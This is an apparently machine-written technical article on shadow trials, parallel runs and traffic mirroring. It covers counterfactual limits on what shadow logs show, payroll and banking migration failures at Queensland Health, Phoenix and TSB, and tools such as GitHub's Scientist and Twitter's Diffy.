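# Shadow Mode and Parallel Runs: Testing Automated Decision Systems Before They Act

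## What a shadow trial is and what it can observe

A shadow trial tests a new decision system, the candidate, on live cases without acting on its outputs. The existing system or person, the incumbent, still decides every case, while a log records what the candidate would have done. Companies, hospitals and public agencies run shadow trials before letting new software decide whether to pay a claim, grant a loan or flag a scan for a doctor.

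Different fields have their own names for the practice. Software engineers call it "shadow mode" or a "dark launch", which is Google's term according to *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (2019), a guide for practitioners. Hospitals call it a "silent trial". *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a clinical version in which nothing the system produces may enter the medical record. An organization replacing its payroll or banking software often does a parallel run, in which the old and new systems both do all the work for a while and the organization compares the results.

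The candidate's decisions have no effect during the trial, so its mistakes harm nobody, but evaluators also can't see what those decisions would have led to. This makes the results harder to interpret than they look.

### How it differs from other tests

A backtest runs the candidate on stored past data instead of live inputs. A test environment (also called a "sandbox" or "staging" environment) is a separate copy of the system in which developers try the candidate on artificial or copied data. A canary release lets the candidate act on a small share of real cases before it acts on all of them. A randomized experiment, or A/B test, randomly assigns each case to the incumbent or the candidate, carries out that system's decision and compares the outcomes.

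Live inputs can expose faults that a test environment misses. Realistic test data are hard to create, particularly when privacy law protects the real data, and few companies pay for a test environment with as many machines as the real one. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured the difference for software upgrades to embodied agents (AI systems that control a body, such as a robot's). The shadow stage found an average of 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 cases of drift from set policies per run that the sandbox had missed. The sandbox was enough to catch some other faults, including every upgrade that made recovery from errors worse.

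With a canary release, mistakes start to affect real users. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, whereas none would in a shadow trial. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", though the purposes differ. *Shadow mode deployments*, an engineer's essay, explains that a staged rollout ends with the new version on for everyone unless something breaks, while an experiment ends with whichever version did better. Cautious teams use several of these tests in turn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the order as held-out scenarios, simulation, shadow mode beside the working controller, a limited canary release, and then full deployment.

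### One claim, from arrival to outcome

Suppose an insurer uses a set of rules to decide whether to pay a claim at once or refer it to an investigator. It wants to test, in shadow mode, a new model for the same decision. A claim for a flooded kitchen arrives.

The insurer's software copies the claim and sends the copy to the new model. The current rules produce a decision to pay, and the new model produces a decision to refer. The insurer carries out only the decision to pay, so the customer gets the money and never learns that a second system processed the claim. Cloud providers sell the copying step as a service. AWS's *Shadow tests* documents a tool that sends a copy of each request to a "shadow variant" and returns only the production version's response.

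If the candidate's code can send emails, collect payments or create customer records, engineers must block those actions or they will happen twice. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software, need similar limits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes a shadow stage in which the agent works on real inputs but cannot write to outside systems or do anything irreversible. Interference is harder to spot when the old and new versions share a cache, a store of recently used data. Google warns that the copied traffic can inflate the share of requests that the cache answers and so spoil any measurement of the new version's speed.

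The log stores the claim and both decisions. Analysts can compare the decisions the same day, which alone exposes many errors. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode* describes a fictional bank whose new credit model goes live with an input that wrongly treats student-loan payments as ordinary spending. Some customers get slightly worse scores and pay slightly more interest, and nobody notices for three months. A shadow trial would have given the bank's analysts a chance to find the error before it affected any customers.

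The last step is to wait for the outcome. A busy website may collect enough data in hours, but the insurer has to wait weeks or months to learn whether its payment settled the claim.

### What the log contains and what it lacks

We can state the limits of the log exactly with some notation. Let x be the input, here everything the insurer knows about the claim when it arrives. Let a₀ be the incumbent's action and a₁ the candidate's. Let Y(a) be the outcome that would follow if the insurer took action a. The insurer can choose any outcome it cares about, but in this example Y is 1 if the claim closes for good within 90 days and 0 if it does not.

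Each claim has two possible outcomes, Y(pay) and Y(refer). The insurer can see only one of them, because it cannot both pay a claim immediately and hold it back for an investigator. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

For each case a shadow trial records x, a₀, a₁ and Y(a₀). What the insurer wants to know is the average of Y(a₁), the result it would get if the candidate decided. Where the two systems agree, a₁ and a₀ are the same action, so Y(a₁) equals Y(a₀) and the log has it. Where they disagree, Y(a₁) is a counterfactual outcome, and the log has only the result of the incumbent's action. The average therefore splits in two:

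average Y(a₁) = (share agreed × average Y(a₀) in agreed cases) + (share disputed × average Y(a₁) in disputed cases)

The trial supplies everything here except the average outcome in disputed cases. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) makes a similar split for the general problem of using data produced under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed.

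Even when the two systems agree on a case, the recorded outcome is valid for the candidate only if acting on one case does not affect another. Imbens and Rubin's textbook chapter *Causality* gives the example of two people with headaches in the same room. One takes an aspirin but still has a headache because the other, who took none, keeps complaining. For the insurer, the likely problem is the investigators' workload. Suppose the incumbent refers 1,000 claims out of 10,000 and the candidate would refer 1,400. The investigators would have 40% more work under the candidate, so claims that both systems refer would take longer to close than the log shows.

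### Ten thousand claims

This invented example sets the workload aside for now. The insurer runs 10,000 claims through both systems, which agree on 9,200 and disagree on 800, an agreement rate of 92%. The results ninety days later are as follows.

| Claims | Number | Closed in 90 days under the incumbent | Closed in 90 days under the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 9,200 | 8,740 | 8,740 |
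| Disputed | 800 | 560 | unknown, 0 to 800 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,300 (93.0%) | 8,740 to 9,540 (87.4% to 95.4%) |

The candidate could be anywhere from 5.6 percentage points worse than the incumbent to 2.4 points better. It matches the incumbent if it would have closed 560, or 70%, of the disputed claims. Without further assumptions, the insurer cannot tell from the log whether the candidate would have closed more or fewer than that.

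The method here is to fill in every missing outcome with the worst possible value, then with the best. Economists call the results Manski bounds, and *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applied them to the way academic conferences match papers with reviewers. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, derives the width of the range for AI agents that choose between software tools. In the insurer's case Li's formula reduces to a simple product:

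width = (best possible outcome − worst possible outcome) × share of disputed cases

With outcomes of 0 or 1 and 8% of claims in dispute, the width is 8 points. A high agreement rate can mislead because the width also depends on how much outcomes can vary. If the insurer measures cost instead, and a claim can cost anything from nothing to $50,000, the same 8% leaves a range of $4,000 per claim, or $40 million over the 10,000 claims. The range has no upper limit if claim costs are uncapped.

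Cases on which the two systems agree cannot make one better than the other, so they matter less to the comparison than their number suggests. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, show that this can help compare systems even when some of those cases have no recorded outcome. If both the old and the new rule reject a loan applicant, for example, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. But in a comparison on a measure such as accuracy, that unknown affects both rules equally and cancels out.

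Scoring the candidate only on the claims where it matched the incumbent is misleading, because those claims are easier. The candidate gets 8,740 of these 9,200 claims right, or 95.0%, which looks better than the incumbent's 93.0% on all claims. But the incumbent also scores 95.0% on the matched claims, since both systems made the same decisions on them. Scoring by matches can work if the logged decisions were made at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, replayed logged visits to Yahoo's front page and kept only those where the new algorithm picked the article the visitor had actually been shown. Their proof that this gives an unbiased score assumes that the logged article was picked at random. With K articles to choose from, each visit then has a 1 in K chance of staying in the sample, whatever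 its other characteristics. The insurer's rules do not pick at random, so the matched claims are not a fair sample of all claims.

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes, so the outcomes in the log limit what the missing ones could be. The analyst must specify how much outcomes can differ between similar cases. The assumption helps when the incumbent has sometimes referred claims much like those it paid, but helps little with kinds of claims that it always pays.

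Otherwise the insurer has to let the candidate act. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide which system handles each of another 800 disputed claims. The incumbent closes 280 of its 400 in time (70%) and the candidate 300 of its 400 (75%). The difference is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +11. Since disputed claims are 8% of the total, the interval over all claims is −0.1 to +0.9 points. The insurer still cannot be sure that the candidate is better, but it has ruled out nearly all of the negative part of the earlier range, −5.6 to +2.4. To learn this, it had to let the candidate decide 400 real claims, so the test was a randomized experiment limited to disputed claims.

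Real trials can have far more disagreement than this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a shadow trial of a model that lists people at risk of homelessness, so that they can get rental assistance before they lose their homes. In September 2022 the researchers drew up a list of 100 people but left decisions to the existing process. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and only 12 received rental assistance. For the other 88, the log records what happened without assistance. This is good evidence on whether the model can find people at risk, but no evidence on whether assistance would have kept them housed, which is Y(a₁) for those 88. The researchers planned a randomized trial to find out.

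### Inputs from the incumbent's world

Once the candidate is making the decisions, the insurer may receive different kinds of claims from the 10,000 in the trial. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. For instance, traffic forecasts change where people drive, and a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), writes D(θ) for the distribution of cases that a model with parameters θ receives after deployment. A shadow trial draws its inputs from D(incumbent), but the candidate's cases after deployment will come from D(candidate). Even if the insurer knew every disputed outcome, the trial would only show how the candidate performs on the incumbent's cases.

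The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a new credit model predicts less risk, so a bank offers more loans at low interest. Some people who used to look risky can now afford to repay, but records from the old model's time don't include those repayments.

A small randomized experiment does not fully solve this. If the candidate decides 2% of cases, nearly everyone is still dealing with the incumbent and has little reason to behave differently. The gap may appear only once the candidate decides most cases.

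### Three questions about any shadow trial

How serious these problems are depends on the decision. The missing Y(a₁) matters much less if someone can know the right answer without acting on the decision. *Shadow mode deployments* describes a team that had built text classifiers to trigger automatic replies to customers. The team ran them in shadow, without sending replies, and had staff check a sample of the logged decisions by hand. Within days it knew the classifiers' precision (the share of the messages they picked out that should have been picked out) and recall (the share of the messages they should have picked out that they did). It did not know whether customers would find the replies useful, and left that to a later A/B test.

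It also matters whether the system's actions change its later inputs. An insurer's decision on one claim has little effect on the next claim, but a car's steering affects what its camera sees next, a situation engineers call a closed loop. Li makes the same point about AI agents, since a different first action can alter every state that follows. In such cases, after one early disagreement, the rest of the log records situations that the candidate might never have encountered.

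Finally, a shadow trial cannot show how people would respond to the new system's decisions. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports that engineers used shadow mode to weed out weak ideas and to persuade colleagues that a new model was worth adopting. It also claims that recommender systems cannot be evaluated this way, because users never interact with recommendations they do not see. That claim is too strong, since a shadow trial does reveal crashes and slow responses, but it cannot show whether users would click. Other responses develop over months, as when loan applicants learn what a new scoring model rewards and change their behavior. During a shadow trial, applicants still face the incumbent's rules, so the log contains nothing about how they would adapt to the new model.

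## Payroll and bank migrations: comparing two systems on the same records

Payroll is about the most favorable case for a shadow trial because employment contracts, collective agreements and tax law determine what each person should be paid. Disputed cases left a wide gap in the insurer's log, but in payroll an expert can settle every dispute by looking up the rules. Experts can't do this for the models that banks run in parallel to satisfy regulators, because no rulebook gives the right estimate of a risk.

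Even here, a health department in Australia, the Canadian government and a British bank each cut short their testing for a large migration and had serious trouble after the switch. But only part of the damage came from faults that a full parallel run would have caught.

### How a payroll parallel run works

The payroll team first freezes the inputs for one pay period, such as hours worked, leave taken, and each person's grade and tax status. It then runs both systems on the same records. The old system's payments go to the bank as usual, while the new system's go to a file. The team compares the two results for every employee line by line, from base pay and overtime down to tax and net pay. Comparing net pay alone is risky because two errors on one payslip can cancel out.

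Someone then has to explain each difference, which may come from an error in the new system, an error in the old one, or an intended rule change that only the new system applies. The team corrects the new system, runs the same period again, and repeats the comparison for several more periods.

The tolerance is the largest difference the team will accept without investigating. Two systems that round at different steps of a calculation can disagree by a cent, so a tolerance of a cent or two per line is reasonable. Applying a tolerance to the whole payroll instead is risky, as this invented example of gross pay for five employees shows.

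| Employee | Old system ($) | New system ($) | Difference ($) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | 3,120.00 | 3,120.00 | 0.00 | None needed |
| Cook | 2,846.15 | 2,846.16 | +0.01 | Rounding, within tolerance |
| Night nurse | 3,410.00 | 3,290.00 | −120.00 | New-system error: no night allowance |
| Technician | 2,975.00 | 3,055.00 | +80.00 | Old-system error: outdated overtime rate |
| Clerk | 2,600.00 | 2,640.00 | +40.00 | Rule change: new allowance |
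| Total | 14,951.15 | 14,951.16 | +0.01 | |

The totals agree to within a cent, but three of the five people would get noticeably different pay. Only the nurse's difference needs to be fixed in the new system. If the team had adjusted the new system to match the old one on every line, the new system would have underpaid the technician, as the old one did.

A parallel run cannot reveal mistakes that both systems make. If the team misread a collective agreement years ago and copied the misreading into the new software, the two payslips will match and both will be wrong. The team can catch such errors by checking some matching payslips by hand against the agreement.

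### Queensland Health: comparing totals instead of payslips

Queensland Health, the state's public health department, had about 78,000 employees at about 300 sites. Their pay depended on 13 awards (legally binding sets of pay and conditions), 205 allowances and about 24,000 combinations of employee groups and calculation rules. These figures come from the Queensland Audit Office's investigation after the failed launch, *Information systems governance and control* (2010). The old payroll system, LATTICE, dated from 1997, and its supplier stopped supporting it in 2008. IBM built the replacement from commercial products, using SAP for payroll and Workbrain for rosters.

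In July 2009 the project compared individual pays in the two systems for 10% of employees. It ran two more parallel tests, but these compared only average fortnightly totals. After the first stage of parallel testing the systems were A$1.2 million apart, or about 0.6% of a normal fortnight's pay. By February 2010 the gap had shrunk to A$30,000, but the February test left out casual staff and overtime. SAP had recommended a full parallel run, but the project board refused because of the size and complexity of the task.

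The A$30,000 is weak evidence because overpayments and underpayments cancel in a total, as they do in the table above. Leaving out casual staff and overtime also removed some of the hardest pay to calculate, and casual staff reported significant problems after the launch. The July comparison was a better test, but it took place eight months before the launch, and many changes to the software followed. A 10% sample can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects ten employees, a random 10% sample has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of including none of them.

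LATTICE was also a poor baseline. In its last eight pay cycles, staff had to adjust the pay of about one employee in five by hand, often relying on their own reading of the awards. The new system was therefore replacing both LATTICE and the payroll clerks' manual corrections. Comparing it with LATTICE's raw output would have flagged thousands of differences caused by LATTICE's errors. The final pays would have been a better baseline because they were closer to the truth, but they depended on the clerks' judgment, which was not fully written down.

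The state government later appointed a retired judge to find out what had gone wrong. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, found that the project team had clear warnings. Brett Cowan, the consultant in charge of the last round of user testing, reported 26 known serious defects. He added that the tests had covered only 60% of the situations the payroll would face, so the other 40% probably contained more. By then the project team had changed its criteria so that the software could pass with serious defects if there was a plan for managing them. David Manfield, who gave the inquiry an expert opinion, pointed out that the team had decided early on against a full parallel test and never reconsidered that decision as the defects mounted.

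The new system went live on 14 March 2010, and the first pay run looked like a success. But that run included no back-dated changes, such as corrections to a roster from an earlier pay period. These began with the second run, in April, when errors in passing data between Workbrain and SAP grew faster than anyone had expected. A parallel run of a single period would have missed the problem for the same reason. To test how the system handles back-dated changes, the team needs to run at least two consecutive periods and include some of these changes.

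Many employees got too little, too much or nothing. In April 2010, about 44,000 adjustments were outstanding at the end of each pay cycle, according to state auditor-general figures reported by the trade magazine CIO. By 11 August, the number had fallen to 16,644.

A full parallel run over several periods would have exposed wrong award calculations and many of the faults in back-dated pay. It would probably have missed other problems that Chesterman describes. Workbrain slowed down because staff entered more data each day than IBM had assumed in its tests. When payroll clerks created files for urgent payments in the same second, the files got the same time code and the system processed only one of them. That fault depends on how many clerks are working at once, and comparing payslips does not reproduce those conditions.

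Data entry had also changed. The new software would not pay anyone without a valid roster, and it rejected rosters whose hours exceeded the award. Districts sent in their rosters on a variety of forms, and payroll staff had one week instead of the usual two to enter everything for the first pay. The Queensland Audit Office found a large backlog on the day of the launch. Freezing the inputs makes a parallel run a fair comparison, but it leaves data entry untested. To test it, clerks would have to enter every roster twice.

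Payroll errors also compound once the new system goes live. During a parallel run, nobody receives the new system's payslips, so nobody complains about the wrong ones. After the switch, each wrong payment leads to a correction, which becomes an input to the next pay run. A risk assessment from two weeks before the launch recommended going live, even though it warned that defects could build up this way over successive pay runs until the payroll became unworkable.

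### Phoenix: the canceled pilot

In 2016 the Canadian government replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The new system, Phoenix, was a customized commercial product, and IBM was again the contractor. Most of what follows comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the government had approved C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of requests for back-dated pay, and decided not to test some others. When the auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions due at launch, they found 30 missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests and had not been retested, and nobody had tested the system as a whole.

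A pilot with one department, effectively a shadow trial, was to run Phoenix in a real setting while the old system continued to issue the pay. The executives canceled it in June 2015 because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, which the pilot was meant to look for, and because a later pilot would have delayed the launch.

On 11 February 2016, the consulting company Gartner delivered a review to the Treasury Board Secretariat, the government's central management office. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and keeping the old system running alongside Phoenix. The executives did not consider this advice before 24 February, when Phoenix went live in 34 departments. The other 67 followed on 21 April. The original plan had left seven months between the two waves, which might have made the first a useful canary release, but the actual gap of two months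 left little time to learn from it.

About 30% of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, and 51% did a year later. By the end of June 2017, more than C$520 million in overpayments and underpayments was outstanding, and about 494,500 requests for changes or corrections were waiting.

A parallel run would have caught many of the wrong payslips. In January 2016 departments were already warning that errors in the data transferred from the old system could leave hundreds of people with the wrong pay or none. Comparing payslips from the two systems would have identified these people by name. It would also have counted the payslips affected by the missing function for back-dated pay, though the executives did not need a test to learn that the function was missing.

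The shortage of trained staff was a different kind of problem. The government had moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and expected each adviser there to handle 200 employees' files, then 400 once Phoenix arrived. By July 2015, each was handling about 150. The center could handle roughly 69,000 files but already had 92,000, and it received another 92,000 with Phoenix. Requests had been piling up under the old software even before the switch.

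This probably helps explain why the error rate kept rising. A wrong formula produces about the same share of wrong payslips every fortnight, but unprocessed promotions and transfers accumulate. Comparing the output of two computer systems would not have revealed this problem, but the pilot might have if the department had also timed its advisers at work. After the audit, the responsible department, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2018), accepted that it had vastly underestimated the project's complexity and that the project had cut functions, testing and training.

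### TSB: correct records that customers could not reach

TSB, a British bank, became independent of Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the next year and planned to move it to a new platform built and run by Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS. TSB moved most of its customers' data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018.

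The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from PRA to former TSB Bank plc CIO* describes TSB's data migration itself as successful and the underlying payment systems as functional. A bank could run its old and new platforms in parallel by sending each transaction to both and comparing balances at the end of the day, much as a payroll team compares payslips. At TSB, that comparison might well have found very little wrong.

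Access to the accounts failed, and up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks (Lunn, 2019, *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*). The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes how customers who could not log in overloaded the bank's phone lines, and how others then queued in branches where the computers were also slow. A comparison of account balances would not have revealed these problems, because it involves no logins or phone calls.

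TSB planned to run its tests, including those for heavy use, largely one after another. As the project fell behind, it ran them at the same time or narrowed them, and testing ended only the day before the decision to migrate. One test was supposed to put the digital services under load with both data centers active at once, but TSB reduced the test's scope around the end of February 2018. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the full test would probably have found the configuration fault that later cut customers off from internet and mobile banking.

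SABIS had recommended testing only one data center to avoid interrupting TSB's cash machines, according to Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem*, a summary of the law firm Slaughter and May's 2019 investigation for the bank. TSB had no separate equipment for load tests, so it ran them on machines already serving some customers. Tech Monitor quotes the law firm's finding that the need to protect those services limited what TSB could test. A shadow trial is harmless only if the candidate system does not share equipment with a service that people depend on. If it does, the evaluators may have to limit the most important tests.

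TSB had also let the new platform handle some real services before the main migration. According to Computer Weekly, Slaughter and May concluded that this "live proving" was too small to show what would happen when all the customers arrived. Those early services were also simpler than the later ones. A small canary release is good at finding faults that affect each customer separately, but overload appears only with large numbers of customers. To find it in advance, TSB would have needed to test with simulated customers or copies of real requests at close to full volume, as web companies routinely do.

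TSB could not go back to the Lloyds platform after switching. The bank did not return to normal until 10 December 2018. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints, equal to about 4.3% of its customer base, and paid £32.7 million in redress. Lunn puts the total cost, including fraud losses, at £330 million. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank £29.75 million.

### Why organizations cut parallel runs

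The most obvious drawback is the double work. Queensland Health's staff were already making about 15,000 adjustments after each pay run. If a full comparison had flagged 15,000 differences and each had taken ten minutes to explain, the work would have taken 2,500 hours every fortnight, or about 33 people full-time. The true figure might be much lower, because one missing allowance can cause thousands of identical differences that analysts can explain together. Still, the work falls mainly on experienced payroll staff, whom the project also needs for training and for the ordinary payroll.

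The project board in Queensland judged that a full comparison was impossible during a standard pay run. Time was short, since payday came less than 48 hours after the pay run finished. But in a parallel run, only the old system has to finish in time for payday. If the inputs are frozen, the team can run the new system a week later and compare the results then, so the deadline was a better reason to delay the comparison than to abandon it.

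Keeping the two systems' data consistent is difficult. Payroll and banking systems store results, such as leave balances and tax paid so far this year, and use them again in the next period. During a parallel run the organization maintains two sets of these records, but only the old system is the system of record, meaning its data are authoritative. If staff enter a new employee in one system but forget the other, the results will differ every pay period until someone notices.

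The order of changes matters too. In an example Chesterman gives from the links between SAP and Workbrain, a clerk adds an entry, deletes it and adds it again. If the second system receives the two additions first and the deletion last, the entry disappears there, and the two systems' records differ even though neither made an arithmetical mistake.

A team can avoid such drift by copying the old system's stored data into the new one before every period. This makes the comparison much cleaner, but it cannot detect errors that build up slowly. If the new system credits each person with an hour too much leave every fortnight, a fresh copy removes the error each time. Without the copying, the error would reach 26 hours in a year. A careful trial needs some periods that start from a fresh copy and a longer stretch without copying, which extends the trial further.

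Deadlines and promised savings discourage parallel runs. Canada expected Phoenix and the new pay center to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by replacing some 1,200 pay adviser positions with 550. Running both systems would have meant keeping more of those advisers for longer. TSB's contract allowed it to stay on Lloyds' platform until July 2024, but the bank had said publicly that it would migrate by the end of 2017. In September 2017 it decided it needed a new plan. Nine days later, before finishing that plan, it announced that it would migrate in early 2018.

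In Queensland, one board member told the inquiry that delay would cost the state about A$1 million a month, or A$12 million a year. That is 1% of the A$1.2 billion that the payroll, which needed about 1,000 people to process its data, was later estimated to cost over eight years. The A$1.2 billion does not measure the damage, because much of it would have been spent on running any payroll of that size.

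The strongest pressure in Queensland was fear that LATTICE would collapse and leave 78,000 people without pay. A parallel run depends on the old system until the run ends, but organizations often replace a system when they no longer trust it. Chesterman accepted that the risk might have been high, but found that concern about it had kept people from calmly considering the alternatives, including better support for LATTICE. Philip Hood, whose team had kept the system running since the supplier withdrew, told the inquiry that they would have continued if the launch had not gone ahead, though the risk would have grown with time.

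## Web services: copying live traffic to new code

Large websites can run the kind of test TSB needed, at close to full volume, by copying real requests to new code while the old code keeps answering users. Unlike a payroll team, web engineers rarely have a rulebook that gives the correct output. But they are often rewriting old code to make it faster, so the new version should give the same replies, and they can learn almost everything they want to know by comparing the two.

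The main difficulty is preventing the copied traffic from causing harm. In 2026, engineers at Meta described two incidents in which test traffic crashed machines that real users depended on.

### How mirroring works

Suppose a user opens a profile page. The browser's request first reaches a proxy, a program that passes requests on to the website's servers. With traffic mirroring, the proxy sends the request to the old version of the code and a copy to the new version. The old version's reply goes back to the user, and the new version's reply goes only to a log.

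Common proxy software has this feature built in. According to Envoy Gateway's *HTTPRoute Request Mirroring*, the proxy always ignores the mirror's responses. Google Cloud's proxy does not wait for them, according to *NetworkServices V1 HttpRoute RequestMirrorPolicy*, so a slow copy cannot delay the user. It also adds "-shadow" to the host name in each copied request, which helps engineers tell copies from originals.

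*Tap compare testing for service migration*, a practitioner's guide, describes a setup in which the proxy sends the new version the copied request along with the old version's reply. The new version then produces its own reply and compares the two. Asking the old version again would be less reliable, because the data might have changed in the meantime. The comparison should ignore trivial differences, such as 10 versus 10.0.

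### Facebook Chat: a load test without a visible product

A dark launch can also test something that has no old version. In early 2008 Facebook was preparing to add Chat to a site with 70 million users. The most expensive part was showing people which of their friends were online. Facebook (2008) gave the worst-case cost of the obvious design, which notifies every friend whenever someone comes or goes:

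notifications per second = average number of friends × users online at peak × changes per user per second

If 3 million users are online, each with 200 friends, and each user's status changes every ten minutes, telling every friend about every change takes a million notifications per second. (These figures are invented but roughly the right size.) Facebook's engineers chose a design that collects everyone's status in one place, and they needed to know whether it could handle the load. They changed Facebook's ordinary pages so that users' browsers connected to the chat servers, asked which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without changing how the pages looked.

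The dark launch began in February and the servers held up, according to *Erlang at Facebook*, a set of slides by Letuchy, one of the engineers. The first real message went out on 6 April, and all users had Chat by 23 April.

Facebook (2009) describes serious problems that appeared as the service grew. Each load balancer, which spread connections over many servers, could hold only so many connections before it began to cut them off, a limit the engineers had not accounted for. The browsers then tried to reconnect, which sent a flurry of requests to the servers, and the cycle repeated. Another fault appeared after many months of smooth running. As the machines storing conversations got closer to capacity, their memory became so fragmented within a few days of operation that they spent most of their time looking for free space.

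By then the site had 175 million users, and more than two-thirds had tried Chat. The dark launch had tested the system at early 2008 traffic levels. The engineers would have needed to simulate several users for each real one and sustain that load for days to find these limits in advance.

### Scientist: running old and new code in one request

Engineers who are replacing only part of a program can run the old and new versions inside it, without a proxy. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) introduced a free library for this. The need arose when GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rewrote the code that controls who can access each project.

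For each request, Scientist runs the old and the new code one after the other, in random order. It compares the results, records how long each version took, and returns the old code's result. If the new code crashes, Scientist logs the crash and still returns the old code's result. But the user may have to wait for both versions to finish, so GitHub advises introducing these experiments slowly and ending them once they have served their purpose.

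GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes a rewrite of the code that merges two people's changes to the same project. GitHub began by running the old and new versions on 1% of requests. In most of the mismatches, the old code had run out of time and the new code had not. In many others, the results differed only in the recorded time of the merge, because the second version to run read the clock slightly later. The engineers fixed this by giving both versions the same timestamp.

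They then ran the comparison on more requests and spent four days working through the remaining differences. Errors in the old code caused some of them. One file had exactly 768 conflicts, places where the two people's changes clashed. The old program reported the number of conflicts using a counter that goes back to 0 after 255. Since 768 is three times 256, it reported 0, which meant a clean merge, and the old code produced a broken file. In another case, the new code was wrong because its developers had forgotten a step.

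Finally, GitHub compared the two versions on every merge for 24 hours and found no mismatches. It switched to the new code within hours, with no visible effects on users. The new code handled 99% of merges in about the time the old code had needed for 95%. GitHub published this account only two weeks after the switch, so it is better evidence about common faults than about rare ones.

### Diffy: measuring noise before counting differences

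The timestamps in GitHub's merges were easy to fix, but engineers cannot remove some other kinds of variation. A page might contain random suggestions, or a count that changes between requests. If the old version can give different replies to the same request, a mismatch with the new version may not indicate an error in the new code.

Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) measures noise, meaning differences in replies that the new code didn't cause, by running two copies of the old code, called the primary and the secondary. It sends every request to both copies and to the new code, called the candidate. It then counts how often the candidate's and the secondary's replies each differ from the primary's. If the two rates are about the same, Diffy ignores the differences.

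It uses totals because checking requests one at a time would raise false alarms. Twitter gives the example of a reply that includes a random true-or-false value. The two old copies agree half the time, and the candidate differs from them in half of those cases, so treating each such difference as a bug would produce a false alarm on 25% of requests.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 requests for a profile page.

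| Part of the reply | Old copies differ from each other | Candidate differs from primary | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account name | 0 | 40 | Probably a bug |
| Suggested accounts | 1,200 | 1,240 | Could be chance |
| Order of posts | 1,200 | 1,500 | Probably a bug |
| Time of reply | 10,000 | 10,000 | Impossible to tell |

The account name and the suggested accounts each have 40 extra differences. Names never vary between the old copies, so even a few differences are suspicious. For the suggestions, if we treat the two counts as independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 46, so a gap of 40 is unremarkable. The gap of 300 in the order of posts is more than six standard deviations.

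We can also estimate how many requests the bug affects. Let n be the share of requests on which the old copies differ, r the share on which the candidate differs from the primary, and b the share that the bug affects. Assume that the bug always changes the reply and that it is unrelated to the noise. Then:

r = b + (1 − b) × n, so b = (r − n) ÷ (1 − n)

For the order of posts, b = (0.15 − 0.12) ÷ 0.88, or about 3.4%, which is roughly 340 requests. This is slightly more than the raw gap of 300 because some of the affected replies would have differed anyway. For the time of the reply, n is 1, so the formula divides by zero and the noise completely hides any bug.

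Matching rates can also be misleading. Suppose a bug in the candidate makes Twitter's random value always true. The candidate will still differ from the primary half the time, as often as the secondary does, so comparing rates will miss the bug. Counting how often each version returns "true" would expose it.

Meta uses the same idea to check whether new code is slower. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, a platform that tests new code mostly on recorded live requests. One of its methods compares the old code with itself over two weeks to measure how much results vary by chance, then checks whether the new code's result falls outside that range. ServiceLab can detect a 0.01% increase in processor use. On one of Meta's platforms, about 80 slowdowns a year are that small or smaller, and together they would waste around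 4,000 servers. ServiceLab still misses some slowdowns because its test machines cannot reproduce the full scale of the real system.

### Why writes are harder than reads

Loading a profile page twice is harmless because it changes no data, but processing an order twice may charge the customer twice. Grab's *This Rocket Ain't Stopping*, an account of a migration at the ride-hailing company, reports that requests to read data were easy to shadow, while requests to create, change or delete data would have written everything twice. According to Twitter's *Diffy* documentation, the tool ignores such requests by default. GitHub used Scientist only on reads, though its merge test was a borderline case because the new code saved a merged version of the project. The code did not attach that version to any branch, so nobody would have seen it.

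Blocking the copy's writes creates a different problem. Suppose a user changes her display name from Ann to Anna. The old version saves the change, but the new version isn't allowed to, so its own database still contains "Ann". When she reloads the page, the two versions return different names even though the new code has no bug.

Letting the new version read the live database fixes this case but breaks others. When a new customer registers, the old version saves her email address. The copied request arrives a few milliseconds later, and the new version finds the address already taken and rejects her.

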